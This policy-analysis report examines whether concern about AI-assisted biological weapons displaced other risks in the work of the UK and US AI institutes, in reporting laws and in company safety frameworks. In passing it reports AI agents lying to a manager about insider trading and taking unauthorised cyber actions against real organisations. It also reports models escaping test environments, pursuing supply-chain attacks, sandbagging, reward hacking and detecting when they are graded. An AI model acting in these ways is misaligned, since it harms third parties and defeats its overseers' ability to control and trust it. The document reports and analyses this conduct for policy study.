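- Cybersecurity experts at Trail of Bits judged that models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks in an attack. They had not compared people with and without a model.
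- A model gave career advice to an imaginary teenager who liked French and history. If the parents were affluent, it recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. If they were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time.
- In a simulation by Apollo Research, an AI agent managing a company's shares acted on an illegal insider tip about 70% of the time, and it frequently lied to its manager about this.

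AISI therefore did some early work on all four supposedly competing kinds of risk. Only bias then disappeared. None of the institute's later blog posts is about it.

In the United States, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, would design tests for the US government. CDO Magazine's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Paul Christiano Named AISI's Head of AI Safety* (2024) described those tests as focused on capabilities relevant to national security. This is the closest example in either institute's early record of a scarce alignment expert taking on other work. It is weak evidence that biology crowded out other risks, because national security covers much more than biology, and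 some of the institute's tests bore on loss of control.

The first joint test by US AISI and UK AISI covered biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and safeguards. They ran it before Anthropic released an upgraded model in October 2024, and published the results as *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The model did much worse than human experts on most sets of multiple-choice questions about biological research, but sometimes did better than them when it could use bioinformatics software. It solved 32.5% of the 40 cybersecurity challenges in the American test. When the American testers asked it to improve machine-learning models, it achieved on average 57% of the best improvement that people had made, compared with 48% for the best of the older models. Both institutes could get round its safeguards.

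In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 model in the first three of those domains. Neither joint test included deception as a separate domain. But AI development is relevant to loss of control, and DSIT listed it under that risk in 2023 because AI that builds better AI could lead to very rapid advances.

#### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, the American institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists five domains and allows for others. The five are nuclear and radiological threats, chemical and biological threats, cyberattack, critical infrastructure, and conventional military power. The first members were NIH, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Energy and ten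 of its laboratories, and the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency. They would develop tests together and share experts and equipment.

Biology was only part of one of the five named domains, so TRAINS is not evidence that officials focused only on biological threats. It does show that the American institute was moving towards weapons and infrastructure before the change of president. The named domains do not include loss of control, deception or discrimination. TRAINS had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, and an agency that joins because it knows about nuclear materials or power grids will naturally propose tests about those.

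### Two new names

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

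Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the promise at the launch, when bias was the first risk officials named, but it is closer to what AISI had been doing. Chowdhury had left a year earlier, and Summerfield's team was already turning towards AI's effects on people's psychology and beliefs.

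Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, that the department was dealing with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme. He added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government could not ignore that possibility. The press release had not mentioned loss of control, but the letter showed that the minister still regarded it as part of the institute's job.

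Concern about biological weapons may not be why the government removed bias from AISI's remit. The government seems to have separated crime and security from fairness and speech, which it could have done without any concern about viruses. Kyle added fraud and abusive images at the same time, and neither is a potential catastrophe. Critics of the change, whose case is part of the wider dispute about everyday harms, could still reasonably see a connection, because biological weapons came first on the government's list of examples.

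The United States announced its change on 3 June 2025, in a different tone. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would be the industry's main point of contact in the government. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) instructed it to make voluntary agreements with AI companies and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

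CAISI also received new tasks, which were to assess foreign AI systems, including for possible backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", to follow the international competition in AI, and to argue against burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. Its list of tasks no longer included discrimination or the authentication of AI-generated content. Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, had stressed authentication in March 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

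Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article published by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the core mission was the same under a new name and had support from both parties.

The instruction did not forbid work on misalignment, but it did not protect it either. The word "demonstrable" matters most for misalignment because testers can show that a model answers questions about pathogens or breaks into a practice network, but it is harder to show that a future model will have aims of its own. An official who wanted to keep CAISI away from misalignment could point to that word. However, the three named risks are only examples, and tests can demonstrate some of the abilities that loss of control would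 require. Looking for covert behaviour in a Chinese model would also use many of the skills needed to look for deception in an American one.

Its work on biology may even have helped the institute survive. Lutnick rejected "safety" as a purpose but kept a testing body whose work he could describe as national security. If it had worked only on discrimination and watermarks, it would have been easier to close. This is a guess, but it fits the tasks he kept and those he dropped.

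### AISI's growth into alignment

In May 2025, three months after its change of name, AISI published its priorities in UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*. It listed six domains:

1. cyber misuse;
2. dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that can do good or be misused, such as skill in biology and chemistry;
3. criminal misuse;
4. autonomous systems, which might take harmful actions without meaningful human oversight;
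5. societal resilience, or how well society copes as AI spreads;
6. human influence, including manipulation and deception.

The agenda is much broader than the examples the government gave in February. AISI had dropped bias, but three of the agenda's six domains concern neither weapons nor crime. In the autonomous systems domain, AISI wanted to know whether models could evade the controls on them and how likely they were to try.

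This work produced a set of 50 tasks covering the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests were simplified versions of the real problem. AISI also found that models could sometimes deliberately do badly on a test when told to, but at that point it had no evidence of models trying to do this, or to replicate, of their own accord.

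Adam Beaumont, AISI's director, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that the institute had tested more than 30 leading models since it began, and that in 2025 it had extended its alignment tests along with those for cyberattack, chemistry and biology. The institute also studied ways for people to supervise AI agents that might be working against them, and released free software for other researchers to do the same.

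Tests for different risks did share some resources, as defenders of the focus on bioterrorism say. All these tests depended on access to unreleased models, and AISI built a general testing platform, Inspect, which it made freely available in April 2024. But the companies had promised access in June 2023 for safety research in general, and nothing in Inspect is specific to biology. Both are better described as common foundations than as benefits of the bioterrorism work that spread to other risks.

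Cyber testing provides a clearer case of spillover, because UK AISI set out to measure how models could help a human attacker and ended up with evidence about how they act without being asked. In 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. *Updates on AISI's work* lists an incident report and then, in October, an investigation of the alignment failures involved. In the investigation, AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. Another study found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pursued such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

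#### The Alignment Project

AISI also began to fund outside research on misalignment. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international grant programme, with more than £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects.

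The projects come from fields as far apart as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system whose reasoning is easier to inspect. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI. Two Stanford researchers are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

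Much of the money came from outside AISI. The original partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and £5.6 million of the later money came from OpenAI. Companies are therefore helping to pay for research on the safety of their own products, which gives them a stake in what counts as a solution. But the partnership also brought in funds that AISI did not have to take from its biology team or any other. About 740 applications received nothing, so money still limited how much alignment research took place, though that shortage alone is not evidence that work on biology caused it.

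### What AISI has published

AISI's blog offers a rough measure of what it works on in public. Up to 26 October 2026 it had 97 posts. AISI puts its own labels on many of them, but most of these name a team or a type of work and some posts have none, so the figures below use a different rule:

- Each post counts once, under the main subject of its title and one-line summary.
- Posts about tools, methods, partnerships, staff or several risks at once count as general.
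- A post about grants counts under the risk that the grants address.
- Where a post shows no date, its place in the list, which runs from newest to oldest, gives the year.

| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Cyberattack and defence | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 2 | 7 | 11 | 20 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
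| Crime and effects on society | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| General | 17 | 14 | 12 | 43 |
| All posts | 23 | 33 | 41 | 97 |

Of the 54 posts about a particular kind of risk, 20 concern misalignment or loss of control and only 3 concern chemistry or biology. The first of these, from 2024, is about grading models on long scientific tasks. The other two appeared on the same day in October 2026. One is about removing dangerous material from the training data of biological models, and the other is about whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools.

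Some of these classifications are debatable. An agent that escapes from its test environment counts here under loss of control, though it is also a security problem. Several general posts from 2024 covered biology among other subjects, including a May update on cyber, chemical, biological and agent tests. Moving a few posts between rows would not close the gap of 17.

The larger problem is that AISI withholds much of its work on biology. It declined to give any details about dual-use science in the research agenda. The published biology results from the joint test of Anthropic's model came only from the American institute, because AISI was not releasing its own. AISI has also so far published only some of the results of its research on how people use AI in laboratories. Part of the safeguards row also covers biology, because AISI's testing of safeguards included biosecurity exercises with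 OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Beaumont, those exercises revealed dozens of weaknesses.

What AISI does release about biology can be substantial. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. It also contains a comparison of non-experts writing instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. (This was a test of planning, unlike Active Site's laboratory trial.)

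The blog count therefore cannot show how AISI divides its staff or money, and its biology team could be its largest. But the count is evidence against the idea that AISI ignored misalignment, since its researchers published seven posts on the subject in 2025 and eleven in the first ten months of 2026. Secrecy may also play a larger role in the public argument than the count suggests, because outsiders see plenty of AISI's alignment work and hardly any of the biology work that critics think led it to neglect everything else.

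### Money and staff

AISI is much larger than CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from 2026, puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. AISI has almost six times as much funding, which implies a little under $90 million, and more than three times the staff. The Alignment Project's £27 million is more than CAISI's annual budget, though it includes outside money and will last longer than a year.

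The British institute has had a funding advantage from the beginning. The government put £100 million into the Taskforce, and in November 2023 DSIT promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as AISI could show it still needed the money. A team with that assurance can hire for several risks at once and start research that takes years.

### Explaining the difference

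The British institute focused on biology earlier than the American one but went much further into alignment, so an early focus on biology does not explain why the two diverged. The Taskforce that preceded the British institute named biosecurity in its first report, and the institute made chemistry and biology one of its two original workstreams on misuse. The US Commerce Department did not mention biological weapons when it announced the American institute. The comparison covers only two countries, which differ in many ways, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that starting with biology leaves no room for work on misalignment.

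In 2025 both governments shortened their lists of AI risks. Both dropped fairness and kept biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. An emphasis on biology might explain why biological weapons stayed, but it doesn't explain why cyberattacks did. Risks that were already part of national security were more likely to stay than those that were not.

The aims of the new governments explain more. Labour wanted AISI to help with national security and crime, and Kyle explicitly kept attention on dangers from the models themselves. The Trump administration wanted less regulation and more innovation, and gave CAISI no comparable encouragement to study loss of control. Before these governments took office, AISI had already lost its specialist on social harms under Sunak, and the American institute had organised its work with other agencies around weapons and infrastructure under Biden.

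Funding probably widened these differences. CAISI has about $15 million, so it has to choose between risks, and it has an official list of examples to start from. Real crowding out is therefore more likely at CAISI than at AISI. To find out whether it happened, one would need to know how CAISI's staff divided their time and what they would have done under a different instruction. Christiano was still its head of AI safety in 2026, and according to Transformer's sources it has kept testing models and doing research much as it did under Biden, even though the White House sidelined it in that year's biggest decisions. But a larger budget does not protect every subject, since AISI had much more money than CAISI and still stopped working on bias.

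The two institutes have similar legal standing. Neither is a regulator, and both can test companies' models only if the companies agree. AISI has more influence through its connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI's duties have no basis in statute. A bill that a House committee took up in June 2026 would write them into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million, which might protect it from the next change of administration. AISI's remit has also proved easy to change. Kyle removed bias from it with a speech and a press release, and a later minister could probably remove alignment the same way.

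## Reporting rules written with biology in mind

AISI and CAISI depend on companies' consent, but for almost fifteen months the US government could also compel AI companies to report on their most powerful models. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require these reports. If a focus on biology excluded other risks anywhere, it should show in rules like these.

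### Executive Order 14110

Most of the order had nothing to do with weapons. Its eight principles included competition, workers' interests, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, and its first paragraph mentioned fraud, discrimination and disinformation before national security. The reporting duties were much narrower. They applied to developers of a "dual-use foundation model", which the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines as a large, general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of such tasks:

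1. "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of target;
3. evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Any one of these was enough for a model to count, so a model that was useless to terrorists would still have counted if it could deceive the people overseeing it. The words "such as" before the list left room for other serious risks. A model with the underlying ability counted even if its safeguards made it refuse dangerous requests.

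Before training a model, a company can't be sure what it will be able to do, so the order also set provisional thresholds based on computing power. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genomes of viruses, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those too. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 11.5 days to reach the general threshold and 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

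The lower threshold was the clearest special treatment that biology received. Cyber risk had its own provision, but loss of control had nothing comparable. Under the cyber provision, cloud companies would tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be used for malicious hacking.

Companies above the thresholds had to report three things:

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process from attack;
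- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was to write guidance on the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on four subjects: biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

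This provisional list fits the critics' description better than the definition does. It included biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, and it left out states, much as Hersman and Nelson complain. It also omitted deception. But only one of its four subjects was biological, and another, self-replication, is directly about loss of control.

Companies had to report their test results, but this duty did not require them to run any tests. A company that had never tested whether its model could copy itself would have had no results to report on that, and one that tested mostly for biological risks would have reported mostly on those. Reports under the order would therefore have reflected any imbalance in the companies' own testing.

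### What the government collected

Commerce had 90 days to impose the reporting duties. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it thought were developing or planning such models.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or acquire a very large cluster within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the general threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". It expected answering to take the companies about 5,000 hours a year in total.

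The bureau's authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. The bureau therefore had to justify every question on defence grounds. It argued that unreliable models could cause fatal accidents in military equipment, that enemies could disable or manipulate models the armed forces relied on, and that foreign adversaries or terrorists could use models to develop weapons. Under such a law, it is much easier to ask about pathogens than about whether a model discriminates against job applicants.

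The proposal would have let officials ask about risks outside biology. Their questions had to cover the three subjects in the order and any other information about the models' safety and reliability, and officials could add more. An official worried about deceptive models could have asked about deception. The proposal left out models trained mainly on biological data, which the bureau planned to cover in a separate survey.

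None of this came into force. The public comment period ended on 11 October 2024, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that an executive order of June 2026 contains some similar tasks, though its oversight of advanced models is voluntary.

The government is therefore known to have collected only the answers to one survey. The bureau confirmed that it had received information but did not say how many companies replied. The Defense Production Act prohibits it from publishing their answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies reported mainly on biology, or whether officials used the answers to study other risks. The reporting power was broad enough that it could have produced a lot of spillover to other risks,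 but it ended before anyone could show that it had.

### RAND and Open Philanthropy

Politico's reporting on the order raised a different suspicion, that a single donor's priorities had shaped it. In October 2023 it reported that an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the network's interest in long-term risks would divert Congress from rules that would restrain AI companies sooner. They were explicitly claiming that some risks would crowd out others, but the long-term risks they had in mind included much more than bioterrorism.

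In December Politico reported on RAND, which also received money from Open Philanthropy. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), the story connected the order's reporting requirements to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes existential risk from AI very seriously. In a letter attacking RAND, the Senate Commerce Committee repeated Politico's findings that RAND staff, including a senior information scientist, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting duties. The letter added that all six recommendations in a senior RAND official's testimony to Congress had ended up in the order.

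In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an interview for a Politico newsletter, Politico's reporter said some RAND employees worried that RAND had become a vehicle for putting the movement's ideas into policy. Some of the staff who worked on the order had come to RAND from the Biden administration the year before.

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that its job was to research important subjects and share the results. According to the Senate letter, RAND also described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, later said in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Both accounts could be true, because outsiders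 can write a first draft that officials then freely accept.

The reporting is good evidence that people with a common source of funding helped write the compulsory part of the order, but it does little to show that they favoured biology over misalignment. Effective altruists worry a great deal about AI escaping human control, so their influence would explain the third part of the definition at least as well as the first. RAND also played down the immediate risk of an AI-assisted attack the day before Commerce sent out its survey, so it was not simply spreading alarm about biology.

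The complaint about more immediate harms is stronger. The order dealt with discrimination and privacy at length, but it did not make AI developers report on them. This was probably due more to the choice of the Defense Production Act than to any concern about viruses.

### The risks that later rules name

By the time Trump revoked the order, the European Union had adopted its AI Act, and a group of experts was drafting a Code of Practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply. California and New York then passed their own laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus across these places that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, as some companies had already done.

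California's SB 53 is typical. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it requires large developers to publish their frameworks and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, report major incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. The group, which campaigns for stricter rules, thinks this kind of transparency is not enough.

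| Rule | Risks named | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation | Final since July 2025; signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding |
| California's SB 53 | CBRN weapons, serious crimes by AI acting without human oversight (including cyberattacks), loss of control | In force since January 2026 |
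| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's list, after amendments agreed when the governor signed it | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, text of July 2026 | CBRN and cyber weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by AI acting without human oversight, loss of control | Introduced in the House in July and since revised; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Sponsor's case for regulation stresses "rogue" AI agents | Announced in the Senate on 3 December; not law |
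| SAFE AI Act | Sponsors stress models that escape tests and hack other companies | Outline released on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft; not law |

Federal legislation has moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three federal proposals in the table would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which has more to do with misalignment than with bioterrorism.

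Similar lists can differ in important ways. California's definition covers cyberattacks carried out by an AI system with no meaningful human oversight, so a human hacker who gets advice from a chatbot falls outside that part of it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows the Californian wording closely but also covers the hacker, because it adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons that a model might help someone develop. The act was drafted a few months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

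The rules also differ in what companies must report after something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. someone gains access to model weights, or changes or steals them, without permission;
2. a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model;
4. a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

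*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of these do not require any harm. The fourth does not apply to deception during a test designed to provoke it, so companies can test for deception without reporting every case they provoke as an incident.

In the EU, by contrast, developers must report "serious incidents", which the AI Act defines by their harmful results. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the scope of this duty as uncertain. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a repository of shared software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a separate breach in Australia. The Code lists loss of control as a risk to assess, but a developer whose model escapes and does little damage may conclude that it has nothing to report. This weakness could matter more for misalignment than biology's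 place on the list.

### Where the wider categories came from

The earliest rules already covered risks beyond biology, including loss of control, so they did not start with biology alone and gradually expand. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models for chemical, biological and radiological risks, hacking, tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. Biden's order followed three months later with its three-part definition.

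Later drafters mostly borrowed from earlier rules. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order, and its definition of catastrophic risk is very close to California's. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) traces the bill to the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft that appeared seven weeks earlier.

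The sponsors of the 2026 bills have said little about biology in making the case for them. Announcing the SAFE AI Act, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that companies' "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her co-sponsor Don Beyer cited recent AI incidents and warnings from experts. Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, promised oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. He had already written of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in the American debate to the announcement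 of Mythos.

Fear of bioterrorism may have helped produce the definitions and thresholds of 2023, which these politicians then had ready to copy, and a defender of the focus on biology could point to that. But the definitions had covered hacking and loss of control from the beginning, so it is hard to give biology most of the credit.

Biology may have contributed more to how the rules measure danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's help with a weapon does not count if it is publicly available, or if people could find the information in much the same form from a source other than another AI model. This test is a legal version of uplift, a comparison that researchers developed mainly in studies of biological attacks, and the bill also applies it to cyber weapons.

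#### Risks that dropped out

Some earlier lists were longer than the ones that replaced them:

- The companies' commitments of July 2023 included bias and discrimination, but the provisional reporting list in Biden's order did not.
- The first draft of the EU Code, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final Code does not include it among the four risks that every signatory must assess.
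- The Great American AI Act would have made companies disclose mass layoffs related to AI and ordered a study of content moderation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act took over only the part on oversight of the most advanced models.

Each of these cuts has a more likely explanation than a focus on biology. Biden's order relied on a defence law. The EU's AI Act has separate rules against discrimination in areas such as hiring and credit. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could introduce one part of a 269-page draft sooner than the whole. All three kept cyberattack and loss of control on the list along with biological weapons, so if anything displaced discrimination and job losses, it was a preference for addressing sudden catastrophes in general.

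### Risks outside the rules

None of the four rules with detailed lists names structural risk. It would be hard to fit into the FRONTIER Act, for example, because a catastrophic risk under the Act must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If banks, employers and armies gradually hand over decisions to AI until nobody can easily take them back, there may never be a single incident that does that much harm.

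Military and surveillance uses are largely exempt. The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Khlaaf and colleagues accuse policymakers of neglecting these uses. The exemptions protect governments' freedom of action, and legislators would probably have wanted them even if nobody had worried about AI and biology.

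The FRONTIER Act's list of weapons also omits conventional explosives. If a model helped someone build a truck bomb that killed 60 people, that help would not count under the list, although the same help with a nerve agent would. Hersman and Nelson's complaint about explosives is therefore correct about the bill, but their complaint about chemical weapons applies better to the companies' testing.

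The bill leaves a gap even in biology. It covers only models that learn from a broad range of data, produce general output and exceed 10²⁶ operations. It would not cover a specialised model trained on viral genomes, although Biden's order would have applied to the same model at a thousandth of that computing power.

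## What AI companies test before release

Laws such as SB 53 let companies choose most of the tests. If worry about bioterrorism drew effort away from misalignment, it may well have done so in this testing.

A company publishes a safety framework that sets out which capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each result requires. It reports the results for a particular model in a system card, usually on the day it releases the model.

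### How a framework works

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. On 22 May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 and, for the first time, activated the protections that the policy calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It got there in four steps:

1. Threat scenario. Someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, wants to build a weapon that could kill thousands of people and lacks the know-how.
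2. Capability threshold. A model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help such people to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and then use it.
3. Tests. In one of several, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much.
4. Safeguards. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic must limit what users can get from it and make its weights harder to steal.

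Anthropic said it was acting as a precaution, without having concluded that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. The decision therefore depended on having tests that could, in principle, have shown that the model was below the threshold.

Only some of the new protections that the biological threshold triggered were specific to weapons. Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI models that screen requests and answers and block those about a narrow set of CBRN topics. The classifiers don't protect against a model with aims of its own. The company also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how much data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights and a rule that two people must approve access to those weights. These controls would hinder a thief with any motive. They also help defend against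 loss of control, because they would hinder a model that tried to copy itself to another server.

Work on the classifiers may have drawn effort away from other safety research. Mrinank Sharma, first author on the January 2025 paper that introduced them, had earlier led a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a misalignment problem, so this may be a small example of a scarce expert moving from misalignment to misuse. But it is hard to know what Sharma would have done otherwise, and by 2026 Anthropic was also using classifiers against hacking.

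OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar, with a High and a Critical level for each category. In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

### Categories added and removed

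The frameworks have changed several times since 2023. The best guides to the current categories at two of the companies are OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards.

| Company | Categories in the first version | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: catastrophic misuse, autonomous replication | October 2024: thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. By September 2026: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and risks from misalignment |
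| OpenAI | December 2023: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, autonomy | April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: biosecurity, cybersecurity, autonomy, machine-learning research | February 2025: biosecurity widened to CBRN weapons, deceptive alignment added. September 2025: harmful manipulation added |

Deceptive alignment means a model hides its real aims so that people will not correct them. Google DeepMind included it in its framework while biology was still getting most of the public attention, and Anthropic and OpenAI had included some form of autonomy in theirs from the beginning.

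The best evidence of displacement in the table is OpenAI's revision of April 2025, which moved autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) to a second tier of "research categories" without thresholds. Biology stayed in the first tier, but so did cybersecurity, and OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the second. OpenAI required first-tier risks to be measurable, among other conditions. Like the word "demonstrable" in CAISI's instructions, this requirement favoured biology without anyone having to decide that misalignment mattered less.

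OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and said it would handle the risk through its usage policies. This fits the complaint about social harms better than the one about misalignment.

### Pages in the system cards

The number of pages on each subject in a system card is a rough measure of how much effort went into testing it. The table shows these page counts for the Fable 5.1 card, from September 2026. A page shared by two sections counts toward the later one. The table excludes the executive summary and the chapter on the model's general capabilities.

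| Subject | Pages | Number of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 17–32 | 16 |
| Autonomy and automated AI research | 33–41 | 9 |
| Cybersecurity | 45–58 | 14 |
| Misalignment | 42–44 and 90–138 | 52 |

Misalignment gets 52 pages, more than three times as many as chemistry and biology together. The 27-page chapter on the model's welfare is also longer than the section on weapons. About three of the misalignment pages cover the model's willingness to help people misuse it, and a few others cover ordinary factual errors, but counting these pages elsewhere would not change the ranking.

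Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 is arranged the same way. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, in which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) looks for what is new in the card, has one heading on biology and 19 on the alignment chapter. The alignment headings include attempts to escape from test environments, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and signs that the model detects that it is being graded.

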